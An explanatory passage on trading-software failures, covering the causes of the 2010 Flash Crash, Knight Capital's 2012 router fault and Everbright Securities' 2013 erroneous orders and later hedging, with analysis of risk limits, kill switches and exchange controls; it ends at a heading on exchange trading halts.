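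Kirilenko and colleagues explain how such a short pause could bring buyers back. In continuous trading, a slow buyer who posts a bid in a falling market risks being the first of many to have a bid filled, while the fastest traders sell ahead of everyone else. A pause removes the advantage of selling first and lets buyers post their orders together. The researchers recommend wider use of short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening. CME also credits the pause with the recovery, though it has an interest in praising its own safeguard.

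Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a draft with the same short title, are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of SPY trades reached the public data feed later and later from about the start of the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the late trades as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders who had withdrawn because they could not trust the prices may have returned once they knew which ones were stale. The labelling began shortly after the pause, so either could have caused the recovery, or the pause could have helped to clear up the data. They call their evidence on the feed preliminary, and a single crash cannot show whether prices would have recovered without the five-second pause.

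### What a supervisor could have seen and done

A person watching the algorithm would have found no malfunction. Aldrich and colleagues measured a drop of nearly 5 percent in the E-mini in the three and a half minutes before the pause, almost the whole fall since 2:32. Someone watching only the price would have seen little decline for ten minutes, and then had 210 seconds to notice the fall, connect it with the order and act.

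A supervisor could have seen other signs. The algorithm sold an average of 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause, about five times what it would have sold at the volume of the previous days. CME publishes the quantities waiting at ten price levels on each side of the book, so a supervisor could also have watched the bids disappear. But trades in the E-mini are anonymous, so no one at the fund company could tell that high-frequency traders were trading the same contracts among themselves, or how much of the volume the company's own sales had generated. The most natural check, comparing the algorithm's share of volume with its target, would even have misled a supervisor. The share was below 5 percent and the target was 9 percent, so the algorithm would have seemed to be selling too slowly.

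The supervisor also had a reason not to intervene, because the company was selling to protect itself from a fall in share prices, and share prices were falling. Stopping at 2:45 would have left the company without more than half of that protection in the middle of a crash. It would have been the right decision only because the price recovered so soon. Each percent of recovery was worth about $22 million on the 40,000 unsold contracts.

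Limits set in advance would not have depended on such quick judgement. If the algorithm had paused after a fall of, say, 2 percent in ten minutes, it would have stopped selling before the low, and someone could have decided calmly whether to continue. A cap of 530 contracts a minute, 9 percent of normal volume, would have prevented the feedback, because sales would no longer have grown with volume. But the company would have sold only about 55,000 contracts by 4:15, when the day's session ended. A fund manager who urgently needs the hedge may reasonably refuse such a cap, but then needs a price limit even more.

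The American market access rule later required brokers to check individual orders, but such checks would have done little in this case because each order was relatively small and correctly entered. A kill switch would have stopped the algorithm at any point if someone had seen a reason to use it.

### The dispute over causes

The official staff account attributes the crash to a nervous market, thin order books and one very large sale made without regard to price. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, his statement on the findings, wrote that there was "no one culprit". The staff account explains why the crash began in the E-mini and why it followed soon after 2:32. It explains less well why the order did so much damage, since Waddell & Reed had, according to Nautilus, made similar trades for decades. Much of the explanation must therefore lie in the state of the market, which is harder to measure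 than one firm's sales.

CME Group replied the next day that the order was a legitimate hedge, made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent while it lasted, and did more than half its selling as the price rose. Even if all this is true, it does not clear the algorithm, because volume counts a contract again each time someone resells it. A better comparison is with the selling by investors who did not buy back. The algorithm's 35,000 contracts were about 42 percent of that selling during the fall. Without them, the remaining 49,000 or so would have been close to what the committed buyers took. This comparison is not conclusive either, because some of those buyers came only after the price had dropped, and because it had, while some of the sellers were reacting to the same drop. CME's point about the recovery is stronger, because it shows that the algorithm, though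 selling faster, did not push the price down once there were enough buyers.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. In their example, only 100 contracts remain at the best bid of 1,000.00. Fast programs sell to those bids, which drops the price one step to 999.75, and they immediately offer to buy 100 contracts at the new price. If the selling continues, they buy back at 999.75 what they sold at 1,000.00 and together earn $1,250. Slower market makers, who placed many of the bids that the fast programs sell to, lose money each time. They protect themselves by holding fewer contracts, so less buying is available when a large order arrives.

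The trading records support part of this. On the three previous days, high-frequency traders did 34 percent of all aggressive selling but 55 percent of the last 100 contracts sold before a price drop. On 6 May the figures were 26 and 39 percent. The pattern was the same but slightly weaker, which counts against the idea that these firms suddenly began trading in a way that harmed the market. The records do not show how much this pattern costs market makers, and the CFTC closed academic access to the data before the researchers could estimate it. The study is also not an independent check on the official account, because that account's description of the trigger drew partly on an early version of the study.

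Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, look instead at the links between markets. While arbitrageurs are active, someone who sells E-minis in Chicago indirectly reaches buyers of SPY and of the underlying shares in New York. Menkveld and Yueshen find that this link broke down shortly before the crash, so the algorithm could sell only to local buyers. At the widest point, sellers were offering the E-mini for over 1 percent less than buyers were bidding for SPY, as Yueshen recounts in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. Anyone able to trade in both markets could have made more than $500 on one contract. The shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

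This explains why the order cost its owner so much, an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or between 2 and 6 percent of the order's value. It is also consistent with the official finding that arbitrageurs carried the selling into the stock market, if they did so before withdrawing. It does not explain why they withdrew. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and Yueshen writes that the true cause of the crash remains unknown. He proposes tracking price gaps between markets, which might give investors three to ten minutes' warning, but a signal found by looking back at one crash could well produce false alarms on other days.

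In 2015 the American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead others about supply or demand. They alleged that he had contributed to the crash by keeping large sell orders in the E-mini book slightly above the market price. CME Group (2015) responded that it had concluded "along with regulators" that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the official account, in which a sale of futures triggered it.

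Aldrich and colleagues tested the charge against Sarao using a record, timed to the millisecond, of every change in the E-mini's published order book. Sell orders did build up in the hour before the crash, as expected if the charge were true, but only at prices well away from the market. On the days they sampled, imbalances that deep in the book had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and thought that he could not have foreseen it in any case. Their data were consistent with the official explanation, and a simulation they based on it could produce a similar crash.

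Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, after the draft appeared. His plea is good evidence that he meant to deceive other traders, but not that he moved the whole market. Aldrich and colleagues could not quite rule out that he did, because some firms' programs may have read the deep levels of the order book and stopped buying in response to his orders, and only those firms know what data their programs used.

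## Knight Capital's order router, August 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital traded 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 small orders from retail investors. Its program ran out of control for about 45 minutes, although people inside and outside the firm noticed within minutes that something was wrong. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It was also short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it had sold without owning and would have to buy back.

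The most detailed account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the regulator's case against the firm without Knight admitting or denying the findings. Knight accounted for about 10 percent of trading in American listed shares, partly as a market maker and partly by executing orders for other brokers. The program at fault was SMARS, an order router that received parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent child orders to exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS alone handled 1 percent or more of the trading in American shares.

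### A counter moved in 2005

The router contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares bought or sold for each parent order, and the function stopped sending child orders once the total reached the parent order's size. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Nobody tested Power Peg after the change. In simplified form, it now worked like this:

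```
filled = 0
while filled < parent.quantity:
    send(child_order)
    # the line that added new fills to "filled" is gone
```

Unlike the loop in the 50-dollar example, Power Peg had no position limit as a second way to stop. The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg during that time.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) prepared a Retail Liquidity Program to attract small investors by giving them better prices. The SEC approved it on 3 July, and it was due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new router code for the program, intended to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no field attached to an order) that had once activated the old function. Setting the flag to "yes" sent the order to the new retail function on servers with the new code, but still started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

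SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The danger came from the old code that remained on the missed server. Installing software in stages is usually sensible because it limits how many servers a fault in the new code can affect, but it does not protect against a fault in the old code.

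When customers' orders for the new program arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old Power Peg function. Knight would have prevented what followed if it had deleted that function in 2003, retested it in 2005, chosen a new flag or checked all eight servers.

The 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million fills in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 fills and 1.9 million shares per order. (An SEC press release gives 4 million as the number of orders sent, but the settlement gives it as the number of fills.) The average fill was about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would probably not have helped, just as it did not help against Infinium's one-contract orders. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

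### 97 e-mails

Knight could have found the missed server before the market opened. Some customers had sent pre-market orders, which ran into the same installation error without setting off the runaway trading. In response, an internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails to a group of Knight staff between 8:01 and 9:30 a.m. Each referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled".

Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording may also have been misleading, because Power Peg was supposed to be disabled and anyone skimming the message could have taken it for good news. Someone who knew that Knight had retired the function nine years earlier might have wondered why it appeared in the router's messages at all. The SEC concluded that including the messages in the firm's monitoring could have prevented the event.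 That seems right, since an hour and a half is plenty of time to compare the software on eight servers.

The e-mails could also have helped after 9:30, while Knight's staff searched for the cause of the unwanted trades. All 97 named both the router and the function, but the staff did not use them.

### Looking for the fault with the market open

| New York time, a.m. | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | Knight's system sends the first of the 97 e-mails |
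| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server floods it with orders; senior staff see large positions building up |
| 9:33 | Trading volume on the NYSE is more than double its recent average |
| About 9:35 | The exchange calls Knight |
| 9:58 | Volume peaks at about six times its recent average |
| About 10:15 | The orders have stopped and volume is close to normal |

The volume figures come from a New York Times analysis reported by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced. The time of the call comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). The head of the exchange, Duncan Niederauer, also said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening.

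Senior staff at Knight saw the positions on a screen called PMON, the firm's main tool for monitoring risk. PMON recorded positions only after trades had taken place, and it could not block orders or give automatic warnings. It also did not display the firm's limits, so staff had to remember them to know when a position was too large. When trading was heavy, PMON fell behind and its figures became inaccurate.

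The unwanted positions collected in an internal account, the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily held fills that its systems could not match to a customer's unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, the sum of its long and short positions, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. Knight finished the morning with a gross position of $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the average pace, the position would have exceeded $2 million in less than a second. It probably grew more slowly in the first minutes, but a hard block tied to the limit would still have acted very early. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was producing the new ones.

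Knight had an automatic price control that prevented the router from buying at more than 9.5 percent above the best offer or selling at more than 9.5 percent below the best bid, both measured when the parent order arrived. Because these reference prices were fixed, the control might have stopped the buying or selling in the stocks that moved furthest once they reached the 9.5 percent limit. But it did not apply to the 212 orders, because customers had sent them before the market opened for the exchange's opening auction.

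One of Knight's trading groups had a different safeguard that automatically shut down certain strategies if they lost too much money. Even if it had covered the router, this kind of limit might have triggered too late. A program that keeps buying pushes up the price of what it already holds, so it can appear profitable at current prices. After 15 minutes, the program in the 50-dollar example has an apparent profit of 405,000 dollars, the same amount it will lose if the price returns to where it started.

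Knight had no automatic stop and no procedure for handling a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology staff to find and fix the problem while the router was still trading. Two people briefed on the matter told Bloomberg News that the staff looked through eight sets of software before understanding what had happened. The "eight sets" may refer to the eight servers.

Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Going back to the previous version often works when new software fails, but here the previous version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it. The old function therefore began running on those seven servers as well. If Knight's systems spread orders evenly across the servers, up to eight times as many would have reached the faulty code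 after the repair. The peak in volume at 9:58 may reflect this, but the SEC did not say when the repair took place or how many more orders it affected.

Knight also told its market-making clients to send their orders for listed shares elsewhere, according to a company statement published by Mondo Visione. This would have kept new parent orders away from the faulty code but would not have ended the loops already running, because a parent order without a working counter is never complete.

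It is unclear who finally stopped the orders. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the NYSE called several times before "deciding to shut the firm off", which suggests that the exchange stopped them. The SEC wrote only that Knight stopped sending orders. Both may be true, since the router traded on more than one venue and the NYSE could have blocked only the orders sent to its own market.

### What happened to prices

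In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those 75, Knight accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent. The most extreme case was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares had closed at $3.50 the night before. They reached $14.76, according to Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak, in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*.

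The market as a whole hardly moved. The Dow Jones index was up about a quarter of a percent shortly before one o'clock, KCUR (2012) reported. In May 2010 the selling had gone in one direction, through a contract on the whole index, whereas Knight bought some companies' shares and sold others' in nearly equal amounts. Its net position was only about $350 million, a figure that left out 95 percent of its combined long and short positions.

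Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, used the event to measure how mistaken orders affect a market. Stocks in which Knight built up large long positions rose by about 4 percent, and those in which it built up large short positions fell by about as much. This is unusually good evidence of price impact because a software error determined the buying and selling. Normally it is hard to tell whether buying raised a price or good news caused both.

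Prices took a day to recover, whereas the E-mini had recovered most of its fall in May 2010 within half an hour. The affected stocks also became much more expensive to trade. Spreads took a day to return to normal, and another version of the study, *Slow Moving Capital and Trade Execution Costs*, found that institutions' trading costs stayed higher for over a week. The error may not be the only reason for these higher costs, because some clients stopped sending orders to Knight for several days, leaving a major market maker with a smaller share of trading than usual.

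Exchanges tried to limit the damage one stock at a time. Financial Advisor reported that circuit breakers halted at least six stocks, including Molycorp, which fell almost 18 percent, and China Cord Blood, which rose more than 150 percent. A trader on the NYSE floor said that exchange officials also intervened manually where they saw strange prices, and caught most but not all of them. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, said in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that the halts had helped to limit the event's impact. The halts may well have helped in those stocks, but they did not stop the router from trading others.

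### Why most of the trades stood

Knight would have lost far less if the exchange had canceled its trades. The NYSE reviewed 140 stocks and canceled trades in only six, according to Bloomberg News. In those six, it canceled trades at prices at least 30 percent away from the price at the start of trading. For Wizzard, the cutoff was $4.68. A buyer who paid $14 for Wizzard that morning got the money back, but one who paid $4.60 did not, though that was also far above the previous day's close.

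Most of Knight's trades were much closer to the opening price, so they stood. The exchange was following rules that the SEC had approved in September 2010, after the crash in May of that year. Market makers had said they could not act during that crash because they did not know which trades the exchanges would later cancel. With a fixed threshold, traders know in advance which trades will stand, so they can keep buying in a falling market.

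Over the following weekend, Knight asked the SEC for an exemption and did not get one, the Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported. Its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, kept arguing for more flexibility. "If it was an error, you should be able to fix an error," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012). Schapiro replied in October that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

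Joyce was right that some of the traders on the other side had gained only because of the error. But canceling the trades would also have hurt people who had acted reasonably. A trader who sold shares to Knight and then bought replacements from someone else would have ended up with twice as many shares as intended. Firms would also have less reason to check their servers if they could reverse the trades that resulted from not checking. The rules still left some losses with people who had made no mistake, such as the buyer of Wizzard at $4.60, and neither side of the dispute had much to offer them.

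### The loss, the rescue and the fine

Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount. According to Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, Knight first put its loss at $440 million and later raised it to $461.1 million. The revised loss was about 7 percent of the gross position.

The price impact that Bogousslavsky and colleagues measured probably explains less than half of Knight's loss. If Knight bought a stock steadily while its price rose 4 percent, and the price then fell back, Knight would lose about 2 percent of what it had bought. On $6.65 billion, that would be about $130 million. Larger moves in some stocks, the discount to Goldman and the cost of repeatedly buying at the ask and selling at the bid could account for the rest.

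Knight did not have enough capital to absorb the loss. On 6 August a group led by the investment bank Jefferies provided $400 million in exchange for preferred stock that could be converted into 267 million ordinary shares, at a price of about $1.50 a share. Knight's shares had closed at $10.33 the day before the error. Companies usually need their shareholders' approval to issue so much stock, but the NYSE let Knight go ahead without a vote because its survival was at stake. One of the investors was Getco, an automated trading firm, which merged with Knight in July 2013 to form KCG Holdings.

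In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million fine in the SEC's first case under its market access rule for brokers. The fine was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, so it can't have added much to the deterrent effect of the loss itself. Yadav is concerned that trading firms can create larger risks than they can pay for. That nearly happened with Knight, which stayed in business only because other firms put up the money within five days.

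The SEC brought its case only against the firm and did not name the technician who missed the server. This was fairer than the treatment of Neil Brookes in the Infinium case, because the technician made an ordinary mistake and Knight was responsible for having no system to catch it.

The SEC found that Knight had reacted too narrowly to earlier incidents, making changes meant only to prevent the same problem from happening again. In October 2011, one of its desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to produce live price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system so that, among other things, it would stop quoting after a trade, but did not use the incident to check whether its other systems needed similar protection. In compliance reviews, staff listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS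 itself malfunctioned.

### Whether a kill switch would have saved Knight

Many traders were astonished that Knight had not turned the program off. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that he would have been surprised if it had been left running for even a minute or two. IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* argued that Knight might have lost much less if the market had had a kill switch.

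The numbers support this, assuming someone used the switch promptly. Suppose Knight had cut itself off from every exchange at 9:40, five minutes after the NYSE's call. If its position grew at a steady pace, it would have reached two ninths of its final size, or about $1.5 billion. Knight would have lost about $100 million if losses grow in proportion to time, or about $23 million if they grow with the square of time, as in the 50-dollar example. Either loss would have been painful, but Knight could probably have survived without giving up most of the company.

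It is less clear that anyone would have pressed the button at 9:40. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, but not that they lacked the means to do so. Staff who could remove software from seven servers during trading could presumably have shut down all eight, which would mean Knight already had a crude kill switch but no clear rule for when to use it.

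The decision was also harder than it looks in hindsight. Joyce objected that a kill switch should not shut down a whole firm because of a problem in one area. Bernard Donefer, a professor at Baruch College and New York University, told Fortune (2012) that market makers like Knight must stay in the market, while other high-frequency traders can stop whenever they like. But according to the same article, there is an exception for major errors, and this was certainly one.

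Joyce's objection is stronger. SMARS handled perhaps a tenth of Knight's trading, so switching off only the router would have left most of the business running. But staff had to know that the router was at fault before they could do that, and they spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find out. They could have switched off the whole firm without a diagnosis. Popper (2012) put the cost of the error at about 10 million dollars a minute, and a few minutes without any trading could hardly have cost Knight that much. A rule to disconnect everything first and look for the cause afterwards would probably have saved the firm, even if it had led to some unnecessary shutdowns on other days.

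An automatic control would not have needed anyone to make that choice. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, a check that ESMA now expects. Such a check would have caught the fault almost at once and identified the router as the source, which the 33 Account could not do. But it would have needed its own count of the shares, because a programmer could easily move the router's counter without noticing what depended on it, as happened at Knight in 2005.

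## Everbright Securities' repeated buy orders, August 2013

On the morning of 16 August 2013, a program at Everbright Securities, a state-controlled brokerage in Shanghai, sent orders to buy 23.4 billion yuan of shares (about $3.8 billion). The trader using it had a daily limit of 80 million yuan. Everbright bought 7.27 billion yuan of shares, and the Shanghai Composite, the city's main share index, rose by about 6 percent within three minutes. The orders stopped much sooner than Knight's had a year earlier. But Everbright then began selling to protect itself before it told the market that a mistake had caused the rally, and the regulator treated this as insider trading.

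### An order without a reply

Everbright's Strategic Investment Department traded on gaps between the price of an ETF and the price of the shares it holds, which are in 180 large Shanghai companies. When the ETF costs more than the shares, a trader can buy the shares, exchange them for new ETF units and sell the units at the higher price. At Everbright, a person spotted the opportunity and a program bought the shares, because nobody can enter 180 orders by hand before the gap closes.

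The firm's president, Xu Haoming, explained the error at a press conference two days later, as reported by Zhou (2013), in *A Dishonest Mistake*. He said that the system had placed an order for 80 million yuan at 11:02 a.m., did not get the usual feedback, wrongly treated the order as unplaced and repeated it. An Everbright executive gave one more detail in Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013). The program that generated orders would resend them if the program that passed them to the exchange did not reply within 150 seconds. A simple version might look like this:

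```
send(basket)
wait(150 seconds)
while not reply_received:
    send(basket)    # assumes the earlier order was lost
```

If a program gets no reply to an order, either the order or the reply may have been lost, and resending is safe only if the order was lost. In Xu's account, a missing reply started the buying, whereas missing confirmations in the 50-dollar example kept it going. A safer program would check which orders the exchange had received before resending any.

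The timing fits this account, since the unintended orders began at 11:05:08, but the amounts do not. Everbright's own review put the 11:02 order at less than 2 million yuan and the trader's quota for the day at 80 million, according to Zhang Qiang's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a teaching case from Northwest Normal University. The review counted 26,082 unintended orders within two seconds, which works out at about 900,000 yuan each. The trader's first basket that morning contained 177 orders averaging no more than about 11,000 yuan. The fault therefore probably changed the quantities of the trader's orders as well as repeating them.

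Ouyang Liangyi, a finance scholar at Peking University, writes in *光大乌龙指* that the trader wanted to buy 24 shares missing from the basket and asked a programmer how the "re-order" button worked. By Ouyang's account, the programmer pressed it to demonstrate, and the program called the wrong function and ordered 24 whole baskets. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) also referred to "program call errors" in a statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. Ouyang puts each basket at about 1 billion yuan, which matches the total closely. But a single basket of that size would have been 12 times the trader's quota, so the figure may just be the total divided by 24.

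### A quota that blocked nothing

Before trading began, an employee had entered the 80 million yuan quota in the system. Like Knight's $2 million limit on the 33 Account, the quota was not connected to anything that could reject an order. A hard block at that amount would have stopped the program after about 0.3 percent of its orders.

Everbright had written the order generator itself and bought the execution system from the software company Shanghai Mecrtsoft. According to Caixin, neither part could block orders above a set limit, and each company blamed the other. A Mecrtsoft employee said that its system only passed orders to the exchange, and that Everbright had chosen not to buy a Mecrtsoft order generator that could have blocked such orders.

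The firm also had a central risk control system that did not cover this department. A member of the investigation told Caixin that the system would have stopped the orders. One engineer estimated that skipping verification cut the time needed to place an order by more than half, and traders at rival firms said Everbright nearly always beat them to the same shares. The department earned 124 million yuan in 2012, 33 times as much as the year before, which gave the firm's managers little reason to slow its trading.

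*Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reports that the CSRC found the system had been in use for fewer than 15 trading days and that Everbright had not tested it enough to discover the flaws. Ouyang adds that nobody had ever tested the re-order function. Uneventful live trading could not replace such a test, because the function recovers lost orders and so runs only when something else has gone wrong.

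Press reports collected by Zhang quote investigators as saying that Everbright's programmers changed the software four times during the night after the error, possibly to shift the blame to Mecrtsoft. If so, every account of the fault, including Everbright's, deserves some caution.

### Pulling out the cables

At 11:07 the trader noticed the abnormal purchases on a monitoring screen, and the exchange telephoned at about the same time. According to Everbright's review, the trader cancelled orders in bulk and shut down the order generator. An unnamed source "with firsthand knowledge" told Caixin that new orders kept appearing and nobody could stop them, so the traders "had to pull out the Internet cable and also the power cord". Only this source describes the unplugging, but it does not contradict the review, since cutting the power also shuts down a program.

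Unplugging a computer is a crude kill switch that no fault in the trading software can disable. But it can stop the firm from seeing what it has just bought and may leave resting orders in the order book.

Everbright avoided the last problem because of the type of order it used. Each order traded immediately against the best five prices on offer, and the exchange then cancelled whatever remained, so nothing was left resting in the book. About 69 percent of the 23.4 billion yuan in orders never traded, probably more because of the order type and a shortage of sellers than because of the traders' cancellations.

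Pulling the plug also came too late to protect prices. In Zhang's timeline, the index peaked at 11:05:56, 48 seconds after the flood of buy orders began. By then, shares in 71 large companies had risen to the exchange's daily limit of 10 percent above the previous close.

### What the exchange saw

| Shanghai time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | The unintended orders begin; the exchange's monitoring system issues the first of dozens of alerts |
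| 11:06 | Exchange staff trace the buying to Everbright's own account |
| 11:07 | The exchange calls Everbright, whose managers are out of the office or know too little to explain |
| 11:15 | The index has fallen back to 1 percent above the previous close |
| 11:30 | The morning session ends with the index up 3.2 percent |
| 11:44 | The exchange announces that its own systems are working normally |
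| 12:42 | Everbright asks for a suspension of trading in its own shares |
| 1:00 | Trading resumes in other shares, and Everbright starts to hedge on a large scale |
| 2:19 | Everbright announces the error |

Most of these times come from the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16*, in which the exchange answered journalists' questions about its conduct. The exchange's monitoring system identified the buyer within about a minute. But an alert alone was a poor reason to intervene, because the system produced more than 100 alerts a day.

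Every order complied with the exchange's rules. The largest, for 996,900 shares, was within the permitted size, and the prices were valid. The exchange received a broker's own orders mixed with those of its customers, so it could not easily tell them apart before they traded. The exchange compared Everbright's purchases to those of 100,000 customers each spending 70,000 yuan.

The exchange checked that sellers owned their shares but left brokers and banks to check that buyers had the money, so when Everbright traded for itself, no one outside the firm checked its purchases in advance. Its orders far exceeded its net capital of 13.1 billion yuan, which was the limit Chinese rules set on its combined holdings of shares and derivatives. An analyst told Caixin that if every order had been filled, the exchange might have had to arrange the firm's liquidation to pay for the purchases.

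China had no circuit breaker until 2016. The exchange could have closed the whole market, but the law was vague about when it could do so, and index futures were due to settle that day. The exchange also argued that the disturbance had been brief. This is its weakest reason, because the index climbed again from 2,103 to 2,148 between 11:15 and 11:30, after Everbright had stopped its program, while rumours spread that the government would introduce preferred shares or let investors sell shares on the day they bought them.

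By then the exchange knew who had done the buying, but its announcement at 11:44 covered only its own systems. It accurately ruled out a fault in those systems as the cause of the surge, but did not mention the true cause. The exchange replied that it could not tell a mistaken quantity from a genuine wish to buy, and that Everbright had a legal duty to disclose the error. It could still have announced, without judging intent, that a single account was behind much of the buying. On another day, though, such a notice might expose a legitimate investor's trades. The exchange did accept that the market needed faster announcements.

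It refused to cancel the trades because Chinese law protected trades made under its rules, and because cancellation would have hurt investors who had sold at high prices. A CSRC spokesman gave a simpler reason in China Daily's *Everbright trading probe nearly done, CSRC says* (2013): Everbright had enough money to pay. The New York rule applied to Knight would not have cancelled any trades either, because with a daily price limit of 10 percent no trade could be 30 percent away from the opening price.

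### Selling before telling the market

Under China's T+1 rule, investors could not sell shares on the day they bought them. Everbright could get around this by exchanging the shares for ETF units and selling those at once, or by selling index futures as a hedge.

The traders sold 253 futures contracts before the lunch break, following a departmental rule that required them to hedge after a system failure. Between about 11:40 and 12:40, four senior staff, including Xu and the department head, Yang Jianbo, decided to hedge the rest. That afternoon Everbright sold about 1.85 billion yuan of ETF units and another 6,877 futures contracts, bringing the futures total to 7,130. According to Caixin, this reduced its exposure to 196 million yuan by the end of the day.

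Meanwhile, the firm's board secretary, Mei Jian, told reporters that there had been no 7-billion-yuan mistake. Ouyang writes that Mei's colleagues had not informed him. Either way, the denial gave investors a false reason to trust the rally while the firm was selling.

The CSRC considered the afternoon hedging insider trading. Everbright knew that a software error had caused the surge, but the buyers of its ETF units and futures did not. Each sale at a price still inflated by the error passed some of Everbright's loss to the buyer. Wu Xiaoling, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told China Daily (2014) that the firm should have admitted the mistake immediately and hedged afterwards. That would have cost Everbright more, because prices would have fallen before it could sell, but there was no good reason for other investors to bear that cost instead.

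The CSRC did not treat the morning's sale of 253 contracts as insider trading, though investors knew no more at 11:10 than at 1:00. A possible justification is that the traders were following an existing rule, whereas the executives made a new decision while knowing the undisclosed information. This distinction may be a fair way to judge the sellers, although it makes no difference to the buyers.

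### The penalties and Yang's lawsuit

The CSRC confiscated 87.21 million yuan of unlawful income and added a fine five times as large, for a total of 523 million yuan (about $85 million). It fined Xu, Yang and the two other executives 600,000 yuan each and banned them from the industry for life. Mei paid 200,000 yuan for giving out misleading information. According to FinanceAsia's *China Everbright Securities shares plunge after fine*, the regulator also ordered the firm to stop trading for its own account, except in fixed-income products such as bonds. It did not accuse Everbright of market manipulation, because it found no evidence that staff had meant to profit from the original orders.

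Yang sued the CSRC in February 2014. He said he had told officials at the exchange and at the regulator's Shanghai bureau that he would hedge, according to Shanghai Daily's *CSRC faces lawsuit to revoke penalty*. In his court papers, described by China Daily (2014), he also said he had acted on the firm's instructions. Cai (2014) reported in *Appeal of ex-Everbright Securities executive rejected* that a Beijing court ruled against him that December. A higher court upheld the ruling, and Yang said he would continue to appeal, according to Shanghai Daily's *Court rejects appeal of former Everbright Securities executive against regulator*.

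Telling officials did nothing for the investors on the other side of the trades, so the defence does not answer the main charge. But if officials heard the plan and raised no objection, a life ban seems harsh. Still, Yang had more control over what he was punished for than Neil Brookes did in the Infinium case, because he chose to carry out the hedge and had about an hour to think about it.

### Who lost money

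Investors who bought during the surge did worst. It was a Friday, so under the T+1 rule they could not sell those shares until Monday. The index ended the day 0.64 percent below Thursday's close, and Ouyang estimates that small investors who bought near the top were down more than 4 percent by then. Larger investors could hedge with futures or convert shares into ETF units, as Everbright did, but the exchange acknowledged that most small investors lacked the capital for either.

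People who had sold index futures short were also hurt, because the surge came on the day their contracts settled. Zhou reports that they demanded compensation. People who sold shares into the surge gained, partly at Everbright's expense.

How much Everbright lost on the trades is disputed. The firm put its loss at 194 million yuan, while Ouyang calculated that the hedged position might have gained more than 50 million yuan at closing prices. Everbright's shareholders lost money as its share price fell 18.8 percent in the following week.

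The CSRC told investors that they could sue. A decade later, the law journal article *证券内幕交易损害赔偿的公私法协作* (Bao Xiaoye, 2023) described the Everbright cases as the only successful claims for insider trading damages in China. But the insider trading was the afternoon's hedging. Someone who bought at 11:20 because the index was soaring lost money because of the software error and the silence that followed, so a claim based on the hedging does not fit that loss well.

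## Trading halts imposed by exchanges, August 2015 and January 2016

The Shanghai exchange traced Everbright's orders within about a minute, but China had no rule that paused trading automatically, and nobody at the exchange chose to close the market. In the United States, a large enough price move triggers a halt automatically, so nobody has to find the faulty program, reach its operator by phone or decide whether the orders are a mistake. A halt is the one control that still works when everyone at the firm fails to act. But halts can also disturb prices, as they seem to have done in New York in August 2015 and in China in January 2016.

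### Price bands for single securities

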